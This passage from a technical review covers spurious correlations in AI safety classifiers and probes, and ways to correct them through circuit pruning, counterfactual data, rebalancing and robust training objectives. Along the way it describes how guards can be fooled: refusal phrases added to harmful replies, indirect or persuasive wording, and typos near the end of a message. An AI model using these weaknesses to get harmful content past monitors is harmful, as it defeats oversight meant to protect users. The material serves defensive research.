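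The activations contained information that the original probes had missed. When Schwarz trained probes for three of the models on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. But text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs also reached 0.865 to 0.955, so the two sides of a pair must still have differed in wording. The new probes could have learned some of those differences instead of harm.

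Prompting a model to classify a message can also make its activations easier for a probe to use. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short classification instruction after the user's message, then applied the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. They trained the probes on several safety datasets and tested them on one left out of training. The instruction raised average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but by only 0.6 for Qwen, whose score was already close to the maximum.

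The names of the classes hardly mattered. Asking Llama to sort messages into "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, raised AUROC by 3.6 points, while adding an unrelated fact did not help. Most of Llama's gain therefore came from the instruction to classify the message. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe measures harmfulness itself.

Finding a shortcut among a probe's features does not prove that it causes the errors. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was absent from training. To look for the cause, the study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any one text. It then measured how much a classifier's weight for each feature depended on a single dataset:

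retention of feature j = the lowest value of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

The minimum is over all the datasets. A feature's retention is near 1 if its weight stays about the same whichever dataset is left out. If leaving one out shrinks the weight or changes its sign, the retention is low or negative, and the study counts the feature as a shortcut. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model.

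However, removing the directions that identified the datasets did not close the gap in AUROC. David and Fomin, one of whom wrote the earlier study, state that these shortcuts do not cause the gap. The probe may fail on new datasets mainly because they contain unfamiliar kinds of attack, or because it uses shortcuts that this method did not find.

### How typing errors disturb a probe

Typos can make a probe miss harmful requests even if it has learned no correlation between typos and safety. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied small typos, such as hitting a neighbouring key, which rarely change the meaning of a request. In three language models, a single typo rotated the activations at that token by an average of 43° to 56°. For comparison, the activations at the end of two different prompts were about 35° apart in one of these models.

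The disturbance was large at first but shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token of a message is therefore most vulnerable to typos near the end.

David and colleagues tested this with a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, making an average of 3.3 small edits to each message, mostly near its end. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A more complex classifier that used the same token lost as much recall, so the weakness came from the token position the probe used.

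Probes that combined information from every token lost at most half a percentage point of recall. They lost more in an extreme test with a typo in every second word. In that test, probes that used attention or the highest score lost about 4 points, one that averaged over all the tokens lost 17, and the probe that read only the last token lost 7.

The loss from edits near the end of the message fell from 12 points to 0.6 when a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens followed the message and the probe was trained and read at the end of that suffix. This fits the finding that the disturbance fades quickly. Training the original probe on messages with typos still left a loss of 3.7 points. All these probe tests used one language model, and the edits changed the text more than most people's typos do.

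### Switching off the parts that respond to refusals

Steering changes activations throughout a layer, so it does not identify which parts of a model produce a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* looked for the attention heads and neurons that made guards pass harmful replies after a refusal phrase was added. Neurons are the small units that process each token's activations between the attention steps.

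They started with up to 300 cases in which adding a refusal had changed a guard's verdict on a harmful reply to "unharmful". They also chose 150 ordinary examples, half of them real refusals, where they wanted the guard's behaviour to stay the same. They left the guard's weights unchanged and gave every head and neuron a gate that could be on (1) or off (0).

Training then searched for a set of gates, M, by minimising

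L = 10 × L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 × L_size

The first term is small if the guard still gives the desired outputs with the gates set to M. In the second term, 1 − M reverses every gate, so only the heads and neurons that M switched off are active. This term is small if that version of the guard reproduces the mistaken verdicts. The third term penalises switching off too many parts. Together, the terms favour switching off a small set of parts that can produce the shortcut but that the guard doesn't need to give the desired outputs.

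The researchers then permanently disabled those parts by setting their weights to zero. This affected 0.7% to 8.6% of the heads and neurons, depending on the guard. The average failure rate (the share of harmful replies for which a refusal changed the verdict) fell from 16.4% to 3.4% across seven guards.

WildGuard's failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The two GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, improved less and still failed on 8.5% and 11.7% of harmful replies. The search had used only refusals at the start of a reply, but failures caused by refusals in the middle or at the end also became rarer on average. The average rate fell by a similar proportion on two other datasets, so the same parts seem to contribute to the shortcut in different settings.

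The average F1 score on unaltered replies fell only slightly, from 75.3 to 75.0, but some guards raised more false alarms. The smaller Llama Guard 3 model caught 77% of harmful replies after the change, up from 64%, yet its F1 score fell. These figures imply that the share of harmless replies it flagged rose from about 6% to 12%. For the larger model, the share rose from about 3% to 6%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making the guards more likely to flag any reply. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model, recall fell instead, from 76.6% to 73.4%.

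The method also worked best when it could switch off both heads and neurons. For WildGuard, switching off only heads left a failure rate of 16.0%. Switching off only neurons reduced the rate to zero but lowered recall from 67% to 30%, so there were far fewer correct verdicts that a refusal could reverse.

Five of the guards also label refusals, so the researchers could check whether disabling parts of these guards had damaged that ability. The guards still recognised 96.9% of real refusals on average, down from 98.9%. If recognising refusals and treating them as evidence of safety required exactly the same parts, disabling those parts should have damaged both abilities. The shortcut therefore seems partly separable from recognising refusals.

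WildGuard's recognition of real refusals fell from 98.0% to 93.1%, so it missed more than three times as many as before. The search had also rewarded sets of gates that preserved refusal recognition. The search's success shows that a guard can lose much of the shortcut and keep most of its ability to recognize refusals, but some of the disabled parts may have contributed to both.

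## Rebalancing the training examples

Switching off parts of a guard leaves its training data unchanged, so the next guard trained on that data can learn the same shortcut. Developers can instead change the data so that a cue appears equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either one. This has greatly improved recall on gently worded requests, but guards have also learned new shortcuts from cues in the added examples.

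### Equal rates under both labels

The author's note in the earlier naive Bayes example occurred in 0.2% of harmful snippets and 5% of harmless ones, so it added ln(0.2/5) = −3.2 to the log-odds of harm. With 10,000 snippets of each kind, 20 harmful snippets and 500 harmless ones have a note. If the developer adds notes to another 480 harmful snippets, both rates become 5% and the note adds ln(5/5) = 0.

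A deep network might still learn to use the note to predict the label. Suppose the developer puts all 480 new notes on fight scenes, while the notes on harmless snippets are spread over every kind of scene. Notes are balanced overall, but a note now suggests harm on a fight scene and safety on a quiet one. The developer can remove this pattern too by including every snippet both with and without a note, under the same label. The note then carries no information about the label, whatever else the snippet contains.

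Developers can also edit the content instead of the cue. If they make a harmful text harmless and change nothing else, the remaining cues appear once under each label.

### Editing a text until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced this approach, known as counterfactual augmentation, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid people to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. The editors had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

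A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was 80.0% accurate on other originals but 51.0% accurate on edited reviews, about the level of guessing. When trained only on edited reviews, it was 91.2% accurate on edited reviews but 58.3% accurate on originals. When trained on both sets, it was 83.7% accurate on originals and 87.3% accurate on edited reviews.

The word "horror", for example, appeared mostly in negative original reviews, and editors who made those reviews positive left it in place. It therefore appeared mostly in positive reviews in the edited set. When the two sets were combined, the word was no longer associated with either label, so the classifier had to rely on other words.

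The benefit carried over to new kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT separately on two sets of 3,400 reviews, one all originals and the other half originals and half edits. The mixed set raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Because the sets were the same size, the gain did not come from having more examples.

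### Why a narrow set of edits can fail

Later tests on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that training on edited pairs helped no more than training on the same number of ordinary pairs, and could make models worse on difficult examples.

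Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editing one part of a text balances the unedited words across the labels, including words that matter. Suppose an editor makes a true sentence about two children false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears under both labels, so its weight falls to zero. A classifier trained on many such edits would learn to check the verb and could miss an error in the number of children.

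They analyzed a simplified linear model in which the real evidence and the spurious cues are equally strong. If editors change only part of the real evidence, augmentation increases the error whenever that part carries less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the evidence's total squared strength. For example, editing half the evidence produces more error than editing none of it.

Their experiments showed the same weakness in RoBERTa. A version trained on pairs that editors had made by inserting words was 79.3% accurate on new pairs of that kind, but 55.0% accurate on pairs that differed in a negation. A version trained on the same amount of ordinary data was 69.3% accurate on the negation pairs. Training on more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, raised accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset.

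The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, the link between the words "not" or "no" and contradictions. On test examples where this link did not hold, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tried to make edits more varied by letting a language model rewrite larger parts of film reviews. In some settings, the model's rewrites helped more than human edits.

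Narrow edits have also caused false alarms in harm detection. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with and without edited posts, then tested both versions on posts that came from other sources and contained identity terms. Training on the edited posts cut the share of sexist posts that BERT missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless posts it flagged as sexist from 16% to 37%. For hate speech, misses fell from 44% to 24% and false alarms rose from 36% to 43%.

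Many of the edits changed the identity terms. This makes a gendered word look like the difference between a sexist post and a harmless one, when the label should depend on context. The change may also be partly due to a general shift towards flagging more posts. In hate speech detection, mixing these edits with other kinds reduced false alarms without lowering the F1 score.

On HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate speech detectors, training with edited posts had the opposite effect, cutting BERT's false-positive rate from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues note that 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words. BERT may have learned from these edits that praise for a minority is harmless.

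### Retraining a guard on reworded requests

Karne tested rebalancing by retraining Qwen3Guard on requests written at three levels of explicitness. The training set had 450 of the 647 harmful requests and the test set had the other 197, with all versions of a request in the same set. Each retrained guard got a new threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, and the results are averages of three training runs.

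The retrained guards differed mainly in their training examples. "Rewrites" in the table means indirect, direct and blunt versions of the same request. The first column of results covers 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered, and the last two cover benchmarks that Karne kept out of training.

| Training examples | Recall, indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Recall, 24 unseen benchmarks | Recall, persuasive wording |
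|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary prompts, OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Harmful rewrites, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites, OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
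| Harmful and harmless rewrites, harmless rewrites with harm words, penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

The guard learned from the original harmful requests to treat alarming words as a sign of harm, because nearly all of these requests were direct or blunt and no harmless examples used the same vocabulary. False alarms on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 13.7%.

Training on harmful rewrites almost completely fixed the original problem, but the guard also learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, because every indirect request in the training data was labeled harmful. It then flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts when they were worded indirectly, compared with under 1% of the same prompts in their original wording.

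Adding harmless rewrites to the training examples removed most of these false alarms. Karne took 450 ordinary prompts and had a language model write them at the same three levels of indirectness. Indirect versions then made up a third of each class, so indirectness alone would add ln(1) = 0 to the log-odds of harm in a naive Bayes model. False alarms on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, while recall on indirect harmful requests stayed at 89%.

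**Hard negatives from OR-Bench** led the guard to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. Hard negatives are harmless training examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones, and developers often add them to reduce false alarms. Karne added 1,350 OR-Bench prompts, many of them indirectly worded.

The log-odds formula gives a rough estimate of their effect, assuming that every OR-Bench prompt is indirect and no ordinary prompt is. With the original harmful requests, about 2% of harmful examples and 50% of harmless ones would use indirect wording, which changes the log-odds of harm by ln(0.022/0.5) = −3.1. With rewrites under both labels, the shares would be 33% and 67%, and the change would be only −0.7. These estimates fit the recall figures of 4% and 91% on indirect test requests.

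But once OR-Bench was added, the guard trained on both sets of rewrites also did worse on the unseen benchmarks. Its recall there fell from 55% to 44%, the same as the original guard's, and its recall on persuasive wording (such as appeals to authority or evidence) fell from 36% to 4%. Karne attributes this to the similar style of OR-Bench prompts and persuasive requests. A developer who tested only on requests reworded by the same method would have missed these drops.

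### Keeping harmless scores where they were

For the last guard in the table, Karne added 450 harmless requests containing harm words, again at three levels of explicitness. Karne also added a penalty for changing the guard's output on harmless text. For each harmless example, training minimised

L = −ln p(correct label) + Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ/tₖ)

Here k runs over the verdicts "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", tₖ is the original guard's probability for verdict k, and sₖ is the retrained guard's. The second term is zero if the two guards' probabilities are identical. If the original guard gives a prompt a 99% chance of being safe and a 1% chance of being unsafe, and the retrained guard gives 80% and 20%, the term is 0.43. This penalty did not apply to harmful examples, so their scores could rise freely.

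Together, the two changes cut the false alarm rate on XSTest from 9.4% to 4.8%. The new examples alone brought it to 6.8%, and using 1,500 harm-word requests instead of 450 made almost no difference. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, and the 95% intervals for 9.4% and 4.8% overlap. Recall on persuasive wording fell from 36% to 23%.

The training set still needed ordinary harmless text. When Karne's only harmless examples were requests containing harm words, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts scores near 1. Keeping false alarms at 1% then required a threshold of 0.9995, at which recall on indirect requests was only 40%.

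Retraining improved recall more than loosening the original guard's threshold could at a similar false-positive rate. When its threshold was set so that it flagged 8.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, the original guard caught 62% of the indirect requests. The final retrained guard caught 90% of those requests while flagging 8.6% of the harmless prompts.

Retraining also changed how the guard represented these requests. Among the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the share with a harm reading above its threshold rose from 13% to 95% after training on both sets of rewrites. This measurement came from one training run and included requests used in training, so it probably overstates the change for new requests.

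Llama Guard 3 showed most of the same pattern. Harmful rewrites raised its recall on indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless rewrites cut that to 1.3%. Its false alarm rate on XSTest was higher than Qwen3Guard's, at 30% with both sets of rewrites and 13% with the harm-word requests and penalty. Karne did not repeat the OR-Bench experiment on this guard, so the evidence against those hard negatives comes from one guard and one source of prompts.

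### Training paraphrases to get the same score

Karne's method needs labels, but another method needs only pairs of texts known to mean the same thing. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, by Punjabi, shows why more consistent verdicts are needed. At their default thresholds, five classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. Setting thresholds from paraphrases narrowed the range of false alarm rates to 11–23%, but detection of harmful prompts fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

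Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guards to give paraphrases the same score. A small language model rewrote replies in several ways and removed rewrites that it judged to have a different meaning. Training then chose one target score for each set and minimised the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the probability the guard assigns to paraphrase i being safe, n is the number of paraphrases, and p̂ is the target. The formula doesn't use labels, so the choice of target determines which way the scores move.

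Training a guard towards the average score for a harmful reply's paraphrases can make it rate some of them as safer. Suppose five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.80 and 0.95. Training towards their mean, 0.41, would make the guard less sure about the three it had classified correctly. The median, 0.15, works better here. But if the scores were 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, training towards the median would push all five towards 0.60, a verdict of safe.

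Pinneri and Louizos chose a target based on how the scores were distributed. They converted the scores to log-odds and checked whether a few were much higher or lower than the rest. The target was the 25th percentile if a few were unusually high (0.10 in the first example), the 75th if a few were unusually low, and the 40th if the scores were roughly symmetrical.

Training towards the mean or the median slightly lowered average accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of replies with human labels, while training towards the new target raised it. The larger Llama Guard 3 model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5% with the new target. Training towards the mean often made verdicts the most consistent, but it did so by pushing scores upwards until some guards rated no reply as confidently unsafe.

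The reported fall of about 58% in variability matches the average relative reduction, across six guards, in how often at least one paraphrase reversed a reply's verdict. For the larger Llama Guard 3, this rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. The rate gives equal weight to three groups of replies, which the guard first scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe replies had a reversed verdict even before training, so the 58% figure does not describe the effect on a typical safe reply.

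Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrases in four unfamiliar styles: legal prose, melodrama, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. In all six guards, fewer verdicts changed from unsafe to safe. But in three of them, more of the confident safe ratings changed to unsafe in at least one style.

### Consistent but wrong verdicts

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a guard that calls every text safe is perfectly consistent. Training for consistency can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases of a harmful reply safety scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The two low scores are correct, but the method of Pinneri and Louizos treats them as outliers and sets the target at 0.90. Training would then teach the guard to pass all five paraphrases.

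Training made the smaller ShieldGemma model much more consistent but barely more accurate on BeaverTails. Its average rate of reversed verdicts fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, while its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%.

Without this training, a guard can also be consistently wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Llama Guard 3 gave a sexist claim about women and computer science a safety score of 0.94, and a paraphrase of it 0.90. A test that checked only for changed verdicts would have missed this error. Training lowered both scores below 0.5 in this case, but the formula alone does not guarantee that. Training still requires labelled examples to show which verdict the paraphrases should share.

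### Generating examples from written rules

Developers can build balance into a dataset from the start by having a language model write the examples. They first write rules that define what is harmful and what is allowed, then have the model generate texts on both sides of each rule. Anthropic used this method for its Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that their newest version was the most robust of four systems against human attackers, but the systems also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

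*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI, describes an open guard built in a similar way. Its rules cover 2,940 narrow subjects. For each harmful subject, the developers specified a harmless counterpart that kept the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changed the purpose. For instance, a harmful request about arson might be paired with one about how investigators determine the cause of a fire.

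The developers also varied the style of both harmful and harmless examples. They based length and tone on real prompts, because text from language models tends to be unusually tidy, and they added role-play frames, code blocks and other formats to examples of both kinds. Of the roughly 1.26 million examples in the finished dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts.

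For an early version of the guard, the developers translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. The developers fixed this by translating both examples in each pair, eventually into 46 languages.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9 across seven benchmarks. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger one, with 4 billion parameters, scored 92.0 and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. Both had higher average F1 scores than the other open guards in the comparison, some of which were many times larger.

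These scores are good evidence that the method as a whole works, but they do not show how much of the gain came from pairing. Four of the seven benchmarks also come from dataset families whose training portions supplied prompts for the generator to imitate. The developers excluded the test portions, but the styles would still have been more familiar than those of a new source.

HaloGuard's use of many harmless lookalikes does not necessarily contradict Karne's result for OR-Bench. The main difference is that HaloGuard's developers created a harmful text to match each lookalike in style and subject, whereas Karne added OR-Bench prompts only under the harmless label. However, each harmless text in HaloGuard's pairs takes one of nine approved angles, such as law, history or journalism, so a guard could learn to treat a scholarly tone as a sign that a text is harmless. This is presumably why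 the developers also wrote harmful requests with educational excuses.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes further safeguards in a classifier for Portuguese legal messages. A program set the labels from a structured description before a language model wrote the text, so the wording could not influence the label. The developers also ensured that the training set shared no stock phrases or paraphrases with the test sets. This prevents a classifier from passing the test by memorizing a template, although this separation could be harder to achieve with less formulaic text.

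### Checking the edits and finding missing cues

An edit is useful only if its new label is right. People can check this, but the work is slow and expensive. Kaushik and colleagues' editors spent about five minutes on each film review, and the study cost $10,778 for a few thousand texts. Even though people wrote the edits, the researchers discarded about 9% of the sentence pairs they collected for a second task.

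Language models are cheaper but less reliable checkers. Pinneri and Louizos tested their paraphrase checker on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the checker accepted a pair as having the same meaning, its verdict matched the human ratings only 64% of the time. Accepting only its most confident answers raised that rate to 92%, but the checker then found just 6.5% of the true matches. The paraphrases used in training may have been easier to check, since a model had written them to preserve the meaning.

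Mistakes in examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless do the most damage. A supposedly harmless example that still contains working instructions trains the guard to pass them, while one that has been made too bland is useless for training the guard on difficult cases. HaloGuard's developers used another language model to find and rewrite such examples. They also had to remove refusals that translation models returned in place of harmful text, including one in Swahili that a keyword check had missed.

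Some harmful texts are hard to rewrite. The model in Karne's study refused to reword some requests, mostly about biology, so the rebalanced data had gaps in an area where missing a harmful request could be especially serious.

Balancing many cues also takes a lot of data. Ten cues that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and a complete dataset would include each combination under both labels. HaloGuard's developers used a grid to combine several kinds of cue and fill in missing cases, but a grid covers only the cues someone has listed.

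Nobody had listed writing script as a cue in HaloGuard's first multilingual dataset, and Karne's first set of rewrites had no harmless indirect prompts. Tests outside the training data exposed both shortcuts, so the developers could fix them. People searching for failures, as in Redwood's adversarial training, can find other missing cues. Adding examples does not correct labels that were already wrong. Friendly tweets in African American English that were labelled "offensive", for example, need relabelling.

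## Training objectives built to resist spurious correlations

Developers who cannot balance every cue in the training data can change the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all n examples:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The average loss can stay low even when the classifier does very badly on a small group of examples. Suppose gently worded harmful texts make up 1% of the data. A classifier that gets 20% of them right and 99% of everything else has an overall accuracy of 98.2%. Another that gets 90% of them right and 98% of everything else has an overall accuracy of 97.9%. The first classifier is better by overall accuracy, although it misses four in five of the gently worded harmful texts.

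Researchers have proposed several other objectives. They differ mainly in what the developer must know about the cue.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

L = max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ, summed over the examples i in group g

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g. A group's size no longer affects its weight, so a classifier cannot make up for failing on the gently worded harmful texts by doing well on the rest.

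Always training on the group that currently has the highest loss can be unstable. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) instead gives each group a weight that changes gradually. At each step, the algorithm draws an example, multiplies its group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to that group's weight. With η = 0.1, two groups with constant losses of 2 and 0.1 would go from equal weights to 55% and 45% after one update each, and to 98% and 2% after twenty.

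Group DRO makes little difference if the network can memorise its training set, because once the loss on every example is close to zero, the largest group loss is too. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue was gender. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached near-perfect accuracy on every group in training, but only 41.1% on the worst group in testing.

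Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. One common form adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the network's squared weights. With λ set to a thousand times its usual value, worst-group accuracy on the photographs was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. Under this penalty neither network could fit all its training data, so the training objective determined which group had the most errors.

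On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the cue is a negation word such as "never", the penalty did not help BERT, but stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

A model can still perform worse on a small group's new examples than on its training examples. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. The added term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 examples as for a group of 3,498. On photographs of birds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

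The main practical obstacle to using group DRO is that it requires a group label for every training example, as Nguyen (2022) points out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. To correct for gentle wording, someone would have to label how explicit each example in the training set is.

### Reweighting and balancing

A simpler approach gives every group the same total influence. The developer can weight each example by the inverse of its group's size, draw examples from each group equally often, or discard examples until all groups are the same size.

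In CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, 16.4% of the training comments that mention an identity such as a religion are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*). A mention adds 0.83 to the log-odds of toxicity. Balancing the four combinations of identity mention and toxicity label removes this difference, but doing so by discarding comments would leave only 19% of the 269,038 training comments.

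Balancing only the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments would not remove the classifier's weight on a spurious cue, because it multiplies the odds of toxicity by the same factor for comments with and without the cue.

Training with fixed group weights cannot always reproduce the result of group DRO. Suppose a classifier has three possible settings. The first gives two groups losses of 0 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 0, and the third gives both 0.6. Group DRO would choose the third, which has the lowest worst-group loss. Minimizing a weighted average would never choose it, because one of the first two settings puts the loss of 1 on a group with no more than half the weight, for an average of at most 0.5 compared with the third's 0.6. Sagawa and colleagues used a similar example to show that suitable weights may not exist.

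Idrissi and colleagues found that group DRO did much better than balancing on MultiNLI, with a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% compared with no more than 69.6%. They suggest that balancing was too drastic there because few of the sentences contain negation words. On their other three datasets, including CivilComments, balancing did about as well as group DRO.

Discarding examples also made training faster and less dependent on regularisation. With weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 1.5 points for discarding, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for sampling equally from each group.

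### Finding the groups from a first model's errors

Just Train Twice, or JTT, does not need to know which training examples contain the cue. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first trained an ordinary classifier for a short time and collected the set E of training examples it got wrong. They then trained a second classifier with extra weight λ on those examples:

L = λ Σ ℓᵢ (for i in E) + Σ ℓᵢ (for i not in E)

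The method assumes that the first classifier relies on the cue, so that its errors are mostly examples where the cue points to the wrong label. In a training set of 10,000 texts, the first classifier in the opening example would get 80 of the 100 gentle harmful texts wrong, and 99 of the other 9,900. With λ = 20, the gentle harmful texts' share of the total weight would rise from 1% to 12%. The other 99 errors would get 15%, even if some of them counted as errors only because they were mislabeled.

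On CivilComments, the error set contained 96.9% of the comments from the group on which ordinary training performed worst. But that group made up only 7.8% of the error set, so most of the extra weight went to comments from other groups.

The first classifier must also stop training at the right time. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) lists overfitting by this classifier as one way JTT can fail. If the classifier memorises the training set, it makes no errors there, so E is empty.

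Developers choose the training time and λ by testing on a validation set, and Liu and colleagues found that this set needs cue labels. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when the settings were chosen for worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when they were chosen for average accuracy. A small labelled set can be enough, such as 119 examples for the bird photographs.

### Training against a model that sees only the cue

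A product of experts combines the main classifier with a second one that sees only the cue, such as a count of swear words. During training, the combined probability of each label is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. For two labels, this means adding their log-odds:

log-odds(combined) = log-odds(main) + log-odds(cue only)

In terms of naive Bayes, the cue-only model supplies the cue's term and the main classifier has to supply the rest. The developer discards the cue-only model after training.

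Suppose the main classifier still gives every text a 50% chance of being harmful, and the cue-only model gives a harmful text full of swearing a 95% chance. The combined probability is 95%, so the error is 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the main classifier learns little from the text. If the cue-only model gives a politely worded harmful text a 5% chance, the error is 0.95, and that text changes the main classifier 19 times as much as the one full of swearing.

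The developer has to know the cue well enough to build a model of it, and that model has to predict the labels reasonably well. The method can also remove useful evidence. Comments with swear words are more likely to be toxic, and the main classifier loses some of that information when the developer removes the cue-only model.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, does not need a description of the cue. It needs training data from several sources, called environments, in which the cue's correlation with the label differs. The model has two parts, a representation Φ that turns a text into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a verdict. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out, w must be the best possible classifier for those features in every environment e at once:

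minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w, Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w, Φ) for every e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose an author's note lowers the log-odds of harm by 3.2 in one fan fiction archive and is unrelated to harm in another. No single weight for the note is best in both archives, so the representation Φ must exclude it. If the note had the same correlation with harm in both archives, IRM would keep it, as ordinary training would.

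When there are few environments, a classifier can satisfy IRM's condition by combining several spurious cues. Suppose notes mark harmless text in the first archive and chapter headings mark it in the second, at the same rates. In each archive, the other cue is uninformative. If the cues occur independently within each class, the number of cues in a text has the same relation to harm in both archives. A classifier that counts cues would then satisfy the condition but fail in a third archive where neither cue is informative.

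The exact condition is also hard to impose on a neural network, so a practical version called IRMv1 uses a fixed linear classifier w and adds a penalty when changing w would reduce the loss in some environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. Unlimited data would not solve this, because IRMv1 would still differ from the full version, and limited samples make the problem worse.

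### Retraining only the last layer

A network may learn the right features but give them too little weight in its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. In training, 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 73.8%, and replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised it to 93.7%. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94%, so it had already learned to recognise the birds.

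Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with a logistic regression trained on a small set in which the groups are balanced. Retraining that layer takes minutes on one processor, but someone has to build the balanced set. They found that new examples worked better for this set than reused training data.

The method cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on artificial images like those Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit predicted the label at most 99% of the time, they could recover the harder image's class from the network's features. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, they could still do so if the harder image showed a digit or clothing, but not if it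 showed a car or truck.

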